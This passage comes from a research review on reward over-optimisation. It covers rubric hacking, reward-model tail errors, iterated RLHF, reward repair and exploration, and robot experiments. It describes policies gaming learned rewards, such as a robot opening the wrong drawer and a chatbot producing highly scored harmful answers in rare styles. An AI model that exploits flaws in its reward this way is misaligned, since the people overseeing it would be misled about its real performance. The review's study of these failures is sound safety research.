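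Later work found that a rubric can fail even when a strong model applies it well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a medical model with an accurate checker. Three leading models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained version was more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight in their data rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised mistakes or unwanted content. An answer can get a top score on such a rubric because the rubric omits its faults. The equivalent for the robot would be a score that rewards distance travelled and smooth turns but has no penalty for broken glass.

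Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also observed a rise and fall in performance with fixed rubrics. In their medical run, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

### What happens with a reward learned from comparisons?

The theorem applies to any score, but the successful remedy used written criteria, whereas CDP's reward is a network fitted to comparisons. The closest test of such a reward in *Chasing the Tail* gave much less encouraging results. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models for the health prompts on GPT-4.1's preferences, using one pair of responses per prompt, and then trained the language model against each reward model.

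| Responses compared | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| From the model in training | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both sets | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training only on comparisons between excellent responses lowered both the win rate and the benchmark score. Adding these comparisons to the ordinary pairs raised the win rate but not the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing, which raised the win rate under the judge without improving the medical content. They note that other groups have trained good reward models on such data, but with up to 20 million samples, compared with about 5,000 pairs from each source here.

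This result comes from one domain and one reward-model design, so comparisons may still make a learned reward more accurate among the highest-rated cases in other settings. It does show that training on examples from the top doesn't guarantee accuracy there. A robot's reward network could be trained on many excellent clips of docking and still rate the top of the stairs too highly, because none of those clips shows what is wrong with the stairs.

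### When wrong answers have more widely spread scores

A learned reward can favour good cases on average and still rank bad ones highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n sampling succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

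Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The largest of n normal values is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the difference in means matters most when n is small, but the group with the wider spread produces the highest scores when n is large. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first as n grows and eventually falls towards zero, even without heavy-tailed error.

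Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives a turning point:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

n = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 (σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

With a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this is exp(1/0.18), or about 260.

The formula only roughly predicts where accuracy peaks. Yano and colleagues describe it as the point where the wrong answers' maximum catches up, and report that it matched the best n well in their simulations. But if half of all answers are correct in the example above, accuracy peaks long before the formula's turning point. A direct calculation gives an accuracy of 50% for a single answer, about 71% for n between 10 and 20, 64% at 260 and 43% at 10,000.

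A cut-off on the same scores has a similar effect. A cut-off of 2 keeps 11% of the answers, and 72% of those are correct. A cut-off of 4 keeps 0.12%, and 56% of those are correct. At 5, only about a third are correct. In the robot's room, this could happen if the network scored familiar floor consistently but gave unfamiliar hazards scores ranging from very low to very high. The hazards' average score would be well below the floor's, but a strict enough cut-off would select mostly hazards.

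Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 pairings of a language model with a maths or coding problem, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71%, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores, which is the condition for an eventual decline.

The decline may begin at too large a number of samples to matter, because the turning point is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. Based on average figures, it is at about 22 samples for one reward model on school maths problems and around 10⁴⁴ for another on harder problems. In the detailed results for four of the six reward models tested, accuracy over all problems was still higher at 8,192 samples than at 32. But accuracy fell sharply on the problems that the researchers classed as reward hacking, from 15.7% to 4.9% with one reward model.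 Stricter selection can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering it on some problems.

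## Do new human labels from inside the region correct the reward?

Most of the experiments so far optimised a fixed learned reward, but CDP refits its reward to new human comparisons as it explores. If the agent enters an overrated state, people may see that state in a clip and judge it unfavourably. Whether their labels correct the state's reward depends on which two clips they compare.

### How labels inside the region can remove errors

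In the room where 100 hazard cells wrongly score 0.95, a cut-off of 0.5 puts them in the region with 1,900 good cells. For simplicity, suppose that each clip shows one random cell from the region, people always choose the better cell, and each round has 100 comparisons.

1. In the first round, about 10 comparisons pair a hazard with a good cell, and people pick the good cell. Suppose that refitting lowers the hazards' score to 0.6.
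2. The hazards are still in the region, so about 10 more comparisons pair one with a good cell. Their score falls to 0.3.
3. The hazards are now below the cut-off, and the agent explores only good cells.

If the clips came from the whole room, only about two comparisons per round would pair a hazard with a safe cell. If they came from inside the region at a cut-off of 0.9, where hazards make up two-thirds of the region, about 44 would. The agent's tendency to visit overrated states therefore helps people find them.

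The example relies on generalisation, because 10 such comparisons show only 10 of the 100 hazards. The other 90 lose their high scores only if the network treats them as similar to those 10.

### What those labels can miss

Labels from inside the region can't directly correct a false exclusion. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and the safe passage behind the glass table scores 0.6 by mistake. In the first round, every clip comes from a cell that scores at least 0.8, so the labellers never see the passage. Unless labels on similar cells happen to raise its score, it stays near 0.6 and the second round leaves the passage out too. CDP's agent can still wander outside the region, so some clips may show excluded places, but these clips become rarer as the loop repeats.

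Comparisons between two bad states cause a different problem. Suppose the region contains only the top of the stairs, which scores 0.95, and the edge of the glass table, which scores 0.90. Both should score low, and the stairs should score lower because falling downstairs is worse than breaking the table.

1. A person compares the two and picks the table. Refitting lowers the stairs to 0.90 and raises the table to 0.95.
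2. The person picks the table again. The stairs fall to 0.85 and the table rises to 1.00.

Both places still pass a cut-off of 0.8, and the table now scores higher than it did before labelling. The loss uses only the difference between the scores, so if training could adjust them separately, each step would change them by equal and opposite amounts and their sum would stay at 1.85. Comparisons within a region can reorder its states, but they provide no evidence that the whole region is worse than what lies outside, because choosing the better of two clips doesn't record that both are bad, even if the person choosing sees it.

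A limited number of labels can also miss small pockets of error. If the agent covers the region's 2,000 cells evenly and two of them are hazards, 0.1% of the clips show a hazard. A round of 100 comparisons uses 200 clips, so the chance that none shows a hazard is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. After three rounds it is still 55%. If instead one of 20 equally active skills specialises in those two cells, it supplies 5% of the clips, and a single round will almost certainly include one of them.

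### Four rounds of relabelling in language models

Language-model developers use a similar loop called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, they collect comparisons between the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this eliminates over-optimisation.

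Wolf and colleagues took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the main proxies had 70 million. In each of the four rounds, they collected labels for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

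Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive beyond that point by the fourth round. The proxy's scores also moved closer to the gold scores. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every design. The distributions of proxy and gold scores differed increasingly at high divergence, even where their averages were close.

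Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the final round. But runs that used only the latest labels had no more data than the first round and still avoided the collapse that occurred in that round. This is good evidence that labelling the current policy's outputs helps.

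Correcting the reward didn't always fix the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies' parameters steadily improved results on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. A robot that already circles at the top of the stairs could have the same difficulty, because it would keep producing clips of the stairs.

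These results come from small models and a gold model whose labels all followed one standard. Human labellers are less consistent, so four rounds of their labels might correct the reward less.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case like the comparison of the stairs with the table. Training had amplified a bias until almost every response from the best model showed it. The researchers sampled four responses from that model for each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added these comparisons to the old data. They then fitted a new reward model and trained the initial policy again.

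In most of the new pairs, both responses had the bias, so the choice between them gave no evidence against it. The new data still helped, because the old pairs in which only the preferred response had the bias became a smaller share of the data. Over several rounds, the amplification of the bias weakened, but the win rate also improved less. New labels can therefore reduce an error in the reward even when most of them give no evidence against it.

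### Comparing the agent with another policy

Designers can avoid many comparisons between two bad clips by taking one clip from a different policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts with a reward that a person wrote by hand and adds a learned correction, g:

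1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a fixed comparison policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Refit g to all the comparisons so far, add it to the original reward, and repeat.

The correction minimises

loss = preference loss + c₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs the original reward ranked correctly + c₂ × average of g(preferred)² over pairs it ranked wrongly

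Here g(A) is the total correction to trajectory A's score, and c₁ and c₂ are weights that shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate. The first penalty discourages changes where the original reward already matches human preferences. The second discourages raising the preferred trajectory's score, so the correction mostly lowers the other trajectory's score.

Suppose the learned reward gives the stairs 5, the dock 4 and the open floor 3, but their true rewards are 0, 4 and 2. The robot goes to the stairs, the comparison policy goes to the open floor, and people prefer the floor. An ordinary preference loss might move the stairs to 3.9 and the floor to 4.1, which would send the robot to the floor. PBRR's loss lowers the stairs below 3 and leaves the floor at 3. The robot then goes to the dock, the best of the three, after a single comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that with n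 such places, comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average before one includes the overrated place.

The same mechanism can stop correcting the reward too early. Suppose the passage behind the table has a true reward of 5 but a learned reward of only 1. Once the robot goes to the dock, people prefer the dock to the floor, and the learned reward already ranks them that way. The loss then discourages further changes to the reward, so the robot never tries the passage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an equivalent example in which their method falls short.

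The four simulated tasks used to test PBRR had flawed rewards. One reward left out the political downsides of pandemic lockdowns, and another gave the cost of treatment more weight than a diabetic patient's health. A traffic reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp. In the fourth task, an agent in a grid-world had to water tomatoes, but it was also rewarded for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes looked watered.

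After two corrections, PBRR had a much higher true return than every alternative in three tasks, and it matched the best alternative in the traffic task. In larger tests with nine seeds, no alternative significantly beat it after labelling began. However, all the labels came from the true reward with simulated noise. Each round also used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which a person could hardly supply for one robot.

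Results were largely unchanged when the comparison policy was randomly initialised, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to its coverage of different states and actions. But the original reward had to contain some useful information, because PBRR failed in the grid-world when it started from a random reward network. They didn't test PBRR on a reward learned from comparisons, such as CDP's. The repaired reward could still be over-optimised. In the diabetes task, performance eventually fell when policies trained on it for much longer than they had during the repair.

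### A grid-world where the agent never finds most of the tomatoes

One of the alternatives, Residual Reward Modeling, also learns a correction, but it compares only trajectories from the policy that optimises the current reward. In the grid-world, its first policy headed for the sprinkler, passing at most three tomatoes on the way. Simulated people preferred trajectories that visited more of those three, so refitting raised the scores of those tomatoes' cells. This increased the next policy's incentive to stay in that part of the grid. The method never explored the upper half, where there were other tomatoes, and collecting many more comparisons didn't help.

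This is a clear example of uncorrected false exclusion. The method had no explicit cut-off, but optimising the reward was enough to confine the agent. The same method had worked well on robot tasks in earlier research, probably because the original reward in those tasks led the agent part of the way to its goal. Labels on the agent's own behaviour are more useful when that behaviour already leads roughly towards the goal.

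Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a version of PBRR in which half of each batch compared two trajectories from the current policy. This version performed worse early on in the grid-world and pandemic tasks, and its later performance fell in the diabetes task. But it eventually overtook standard PBRR in the pandemic task, so comparing the agent's own trajectories with each other can still add useful detail.

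A fixed comparison policy has the opposite weakness, because comparisons with it become less informative as the agent improves. Suppose an excellent trip has a reward of 10, a decent trip has 8 and standing still has 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the excellent trip beats standing still 99.995% of the time and the decent trip beats it 99.97% of the time. These win rates barely distinguish the two trips, whereas a direct comparison favours the excellent one 88% of the time.

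Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that comparing responses with those of a fixed, poor policy can delay learning for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They compare responses from the two most recent policies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify the same problem and periodically replace the comparison policy with an improved one. A fixed policy may therefore be enough to expose a severe error, such as a high score for the stairs, but ranking good behaviours requires a better comparison policy.

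### Labels near the current policy

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, focus on behaviour close to the agent's current policy. They found that reward models were reliable on trajectories similar to the labelled data but less reliable on unfamiliar ones encountered during exploration. Errors near the current policy are especially harmful because they directly misguide its next update.

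Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration, extends exploration into nearby behaviour that the agent has rarely sampled and selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for people to compare. In continuous control tasks, such as moving simulated robots, it made better use of labels and experience than the alternatives they tested. Zhu (2024) also found, in an earlier version titled *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that encouraging diverse feedback made human labels more useful.

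If the region's cut-off is 0.8, this approach might explore a nearby passage that scores 0.75 and show that it deserves a higher score. It is less likely to help with useful passages far from the region.

Two related methods change where the clips come from in other ways. *PB²* (2025) trains several policies at once, rewards them for being distinguishable, and draws comparisons from all of them. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for visiting states that are common in the preference data but rare in its recent experience. Suppose the passage makes up 2% of the preference data and 0.5% of recent visits, while the dock makes up 10% and 20%. The ratios of preference data to recent visits are 4 and 0.5, so the passage gets the larger bonus. This can bring the agent back to a neglected place that people liked, but a place absent from the preference data gets almost no bonus.

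### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

Optimistic exploration treats uncertain options as though they were good, so that the agent tries them and people can label the result. If the passage has an estimated reward of 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.3, its optimistic score is 0.9, which is above a cut-off of 0.8. An unfamiliar staircase with the same estimate and margin would also be allowed. Optimism can therefore correct false exclusions, but it also sends the agent to places that may be dangerous. Pessimistic safeguards instead lower the scores of uncertain options.

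*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early method of this kind, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting states whose learned reward is uncertain. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added this bonus to a method that learns a reward from scratch, its early performance matched PBRR's in the traffic task but was worse in the others. They suspect that seeking uncertainty helps less when most unfamiliar states are bad. For example, most untried ways of giving insulin would harm the patient and reveal little about good treatment.

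In large language models, measuring uncertainty directly is expensive. Several methods instead fit the reward model with a bonus for making the best achievable policy look good:

bonus = maximum over policies of [expected learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy]

An exploratory bonus is meant to make the reward model give higher scores to responses that the comparisons don't rule out. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the usual KL penalty, the bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

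Preference scores have no natural zero, so training can increase the bonus without making unfamiliar responses more attractive than familiar ones. For each prompt, the maximum equals λ ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(score/λ) over the reference policy's responses. Adding 5 to every score therefore raises the bonus by 5 without changing the best policy. With several other measures of divergence, the bonus favours responses that the reference policy already produces often.

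Li, Oh and Li replace it with the General Exploratory Bonus, which rewards the policy for giving less probability to responses that the reference policy tends to produce, leaving more for rarer ones. In practice, they apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that it doesn't suppress the preferred ones.

The experiments tested three versions over three rounds of training with two language models. With the KL penalty, win rates were 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary repeated DPO, whereas the faulty bonus made no difference. The gain was larger on maths problems that a third model had failed to solve in two attempts. On three maths benchmarks, the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62% or 63%. A program checked the answers during that training, so any correct answer the model found received a reliable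 label. Human judgements of unfamiliar robot behaviour may be less reliable.

Earlier bonuses sometimes worked in practice because their implementations used approximations that departed from the faulty formula. One remedy is to measure scores relative to a chosen policy, which sets the zero point, but Li and Yan show that this may not be enough. In their example, one option has a reward of 1 and two others have 0, and the chosen policy favours the good option. Estimates of how the two bad options compare with the good one are uncertain, so the method samples the bad options more. It then compares them with each other, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty about how they compare with the good one.

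Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(R/λ)/2 rounds, where R is the largest possible reward. That is about 11,000 rounds when R/λ is 10. An exploration bonus can therefore produce the same uninformative comparisons as a region full of bad states.

### Which errors each kind of comparison can reveal

| Clips that people compare | Errors they can reveal | Errors they tend to miss |
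|---|---|---|
| Two from inside the region | False inclusions, if the region also contains good states | False exclusions, or a region that is bad throughout |
| One from the current policy and one from a fixed comparison policy | Severe overrating of the current policy's behaviour | Good states that neither policy visits, and small differences between good behaviours |
| Familiar and unfamiliar behaviour near the current policy | Errors close to the current behaviour, on either side of the cut-off | False exclusions far from the current behaviour |
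| Uncertain behaviour and a recent policy's behaviour | False exclusions with uncertain scores | States with confidently wrong low scores |

The best mixture also depends on how many errors the region contains. In the room with 100 overrated cells and a cut-off of 0.9, 44% of random pairs from inside the region compare a hazard with a safe cell. If one clip comes from the region and the other from anywhere in the room, the figure rises to 66%. At a cut-off of 0.5, where most of the region is good, the same change lowers it from about 10% to 6%. Clips from outside are therefore most useful for finding hazards when false inclusions make up most of the region. Even in a mostly good region, a designer needs some clips from outside, because pairs from inside never show the safe passage behind the table.

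## Do the language-model findings carry over to agents that act in an environment?

Robots and simulated agents can also over-optimise a learned reward. In several control experiments, training produced behaviour that had a high learned reward but performed poorly on the true task. Nearly all of these agents were trained to maximise the reward, whereas CDP's agent explores any state whose learned reward is above a cut-off. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong with CDP than of how often it will happen.

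### How an exploring agent differs from a language model

A reward cut-off usually puts less optimisation pressure on the learned reward than maximisation does, because an agent that explores the region above the cut-off evenly spends little time in any one overrated state. This protection weakens as the number of overrated states grows.

CDP rescales scores to between 0 and 1, which stops rewards from growing without limit but doesn't change the order of the states. A state wrongly ranked in the top 1% therefore stays there. The diversity term can help or hurt, as it did in the room with 100 overrated cells.

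Lacking a trained reference policy mostly adds to the risk of over-optimisation. A language model starts reinforcement learning already able to write sensible text, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that text. A skill-discovery agent starts with nearly random movements, so it has no good behaviour to stay close to. It also has to move far from its starting policy to become useful, so the divergence at which a language model's performance peaks is a poor guide to where the agent's will peak. However, an agent with poor control may be unable to reach the states that the learned reward overrates, and its risk would then grow as its control improves.

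A reward model usually scores a language model's response once, but a robot can collect the same mistaken reward at every step, so the error adds up. Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps and ends early if the robot docks. A robot that crosses 20 steps of floor at 0.5 each and then docks for 0.95 earns 10.95 in total. If it crosses the same floor but spends the remaining 80 steps at the top of the stairs, wrongly scored at 0.85 per step, it earns 78. Staying at the stairs therefore earns more in total, even though each step there scores less than docking.

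If we subtract 1 from every score, docking earns −10.05 and the stairs earn −22, so docking scores higher. We can't tell which version is right from comparisons between clips of equal length, because they don't fix the zero point. CDP's two-dimensional room avoids this problem because every episode there has 100 steps.

Finally, CDP's skills can reach good states by bad routes, a problem that language-model experiments can't reveal when they score whole responses.

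### How adding up rewards can turn a gain into a loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains over-optimisation geometrically. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. Training therefore moves the policy through the set of achievable occupancy measures, in whichever direction raises the learned reward fastest. This set has flat boundaries, partly because time spent in one place can't also be spent in another.

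Suppose the robot divides its time freely between idling, the dock and the stairs:

| | Idle | Dock | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

The robot starts out idle. It can raise the learned reward fastest by replacing idle time with time at the dock and the stairs, in a ratio of 3 to 4. When no idle time is left, it spends 43% of its time at the dock and 57% at the stairs. Its true reward has risen from 0 to 0.43, and its learned reward has risen to 1.06. It can now raise the learned reward only by replacing dock time with stair time. By the end, it is always at the stairs, with a learned reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 0.

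The reversal happens when the policy reaches a boundary. Until then, true reward rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90° (it is about 65° in this example). At the boundary, the policy has to slide along it, and that new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller, but more likely with more optimisation, because the policy meets more boundaries and moves along them in directions that raise the learned reward ever more slowly.

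The same analysis gives a stopping rule. If θ is the largest plausible angle between the learned and true rewards, training should stop when

learned-reward gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the rate when the policy can move freely

In the example, sin 65° is about 0.9, and the rate drops to 8% of its initial value at the boundary, so the rule stops the robot exactly at the peak. The rule is deliberately cautious and stops as soon as any plausible true reward would start to fall.

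The researchers tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and decision trees. They drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3% of about 30,400 cases, the true reward fell below an earlier peak. The fall tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no clear difference. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world.

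The 19.3% figure isn't an estimate for preference learning, because random mixtures may have quite different errors from those of a network fitted to human comparisons. The mechanism does carry over, since it needs only limited time and rewards that add up. The finding about future rewards is also relevant to HaSD, whose discount factor of 0.99 matches the highest used in the main experiments.

### Why a low average error doesn't guarantee good behaviour

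To use the stopping rule, a designer needs a limit on how wrong the learned reward is. Its average error on labelled data can be a misleading guide, as Lukas shows in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a post summarising a 2025 paper about regret. Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

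The paper's first result is that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the training data gives some probability to every action in every state. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data, so in a large environment it can be too small to achieve in practice.

The second result fixes the limit on average error in advance. If some bad policy uses only states and actions that are sufficiently rare in the data, a learned reward can meet the limit and still make that policy optimal. The proof constructs a reward that is very high for those rare states and actions and correct everywhere else. If many bad policies each use entirely different states and actions, no data distribution is safe, because none can cover them all well.

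Lukas gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, and one with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in the training data. The reward model could rate harmful answers in that style highly with almost no effect on its average error, and the chatbot could then learn to produce them.

The robot's room has the same weakness. In the version where 100 hazard cells score 0.95 instead of 0, hazards make up two-thirds of the region above the 0.9 cut-off, yet the average error over all 10,000 cells is only 0.0095, a figure that would probably please a designer.

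These worst-case results show that training could produce such a reward, but not how likely that is. The condition also depends on everything the bad policy does, including the route it takes. The theorem may therefore not cover a robot that crosses well-labelled floor to reach the stairs, even though its reward could still be dangerously wrong at the stairs.

### Accurate rewards that produced useless robots

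Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) found this mismatch in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated good and bad behaviour by adding noise to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. They then fitted a reward to those labels and trained one policy on it and another on the true reward, repeating each with three random seeds.

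| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
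| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In every task, the worse policy scored higher on the learned reward. Poor training can't explain this result, because the policy succeeded at optimising that reward.

In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it also rewarded certain joint velocities that had nothing to do with the task. Removing such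 irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance.

A cut-off on total learned reward might not have helped. In the reaching task, any cut-off between 3.4 and 45.0 would accept the spinning robot's average run and reject the good robot's average run.

However, Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training the policy. CDP keeps collecting labels, so people would probably see clips of the spinning arm and rate them poorly. The study also compares final policies, so it doesn't show whether true performance rose before it collapsed.

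### When more labels come from good behaviour

Relabelling also brings a risk, because as the agent improves, it changes what people label. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward alongside an agent that supplied the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward had captured the task, the new agent should have learned it too.

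An experiment with the simulated Half-Cheetah robot varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents trained on each reward. When the first agent trained longer, it earned a higher true return, but the new agents earned a lower one. Testing only the first agent would have suggested that longer training improved the learned reward.

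McKinney and colleagues suspect that the labels had become too concentrated. Most of the labelled clips showed good behaviour when the first agent trained for 8 million steps in total, but they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly when it trained for 1 million. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it needs a reward that can guide it towards good behaviour. They didn't test this explanation separately, and they found no significant effect of longer training in their smaller, grid-like environments.

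If they are right, CDP's growing reliance on clips from highly rated states may be a weakness, because those clips would provide little information about where to set the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable states. CDP is partly protected because its decoder trains only on states the agent has visited, so a mistakenly high score for an unvisited state can't give that state a skill code.

A second experiment shows how such mistaken scores can affect new agents. The original agent earned a true reward for staying in the inner part of a divided space. It mostly stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outer part. A single reward network sometimes gave very high scores to places in the outer part. Among new agents trained on that network, almost as many did substantially worse than the original agent as did substantially better. When the researchers averaged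 five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging made little difference to the original agent, so once again the problem could not be detected from its performance.

### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested much larger reward models on robot arms. One of these, Robometer, takes eight images of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that the robot carried out the instruction. In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer. The researchers counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, at least about another 20 mm.

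A policy that had learned from demonstrations was trained further with PPO for 5,040 attempts. Some runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and others used the simulator's exact measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Over 512 test scenes, the starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Across five runs with Robometer, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's measure, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect to Robometer.

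The researchers also ran some of the policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. The robot improved if only success matters. But its wrong-drawer failures rose slightly more than its successes, so it got worse overall if each of those failures cancels out more than about 94% of the value of a success.

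Wrong-drawer failures became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes on average. On the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most accomplished little and scored low. Under the exponential tilting that a KL penalty produces, gentle optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both far above that average, so both grew at the expense of the other failures.

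Whether training with the same reward model helps or harms depends heavily on the layout of the scene. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The reward model, Robometer, gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to 88%.

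Stronger optimisation produced clear over-optimisation. In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing different robot behaviour. In two runs with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and from 0.36 to 0.78. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Learned reward rose while true performance fell below where it started, which resembles the later part of the language-model curves.

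### What a stricter cut-off would have kept

Hussonnois and colleagues varied the cut-off in CDP but didn't report the true reward of the states inside the region. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing a cut-off when they sorted 20,992 attempts at the drawer task by Robometer score and counted the outcomes among the highest-scoring attempts. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

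| Attempts kept | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,992 | 30% | 17% | 52% |
| Top 256 (1.2%) | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Top 64 (0.3%) | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Top 16 (0.08%) | 19% | 81% | 0% |

Keeping only the top 256 attempts removes every failure except the wrong-drawer ones. The share of successes rises modestly, but the share of wrong-drawer failures more than triples. Tightening the cut-off further doesn't help. The drop in successes to 19% may be chance, because it is based on only 16 attempts, but the large share of wrong-drawer failures among the top 256 is harder to explain that way.

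Robometer looked good by the usual standard, scoring a randomly chosen success from these attempts above a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time. It does this mainly by recognising attempts that accomplished little, but a strict cut-off has already removed those.

The ranking is still an imperfect test of CDP. It covers whole attempts instead of individual states, and the attempts came from policies at several stages of training. Half of those policies used a reward that also included a separate success detector. No agent explored inside the selected set, so the ranking can't show whether exploration would have reduced or worsened the problem.

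### HaSD with only 40 labels

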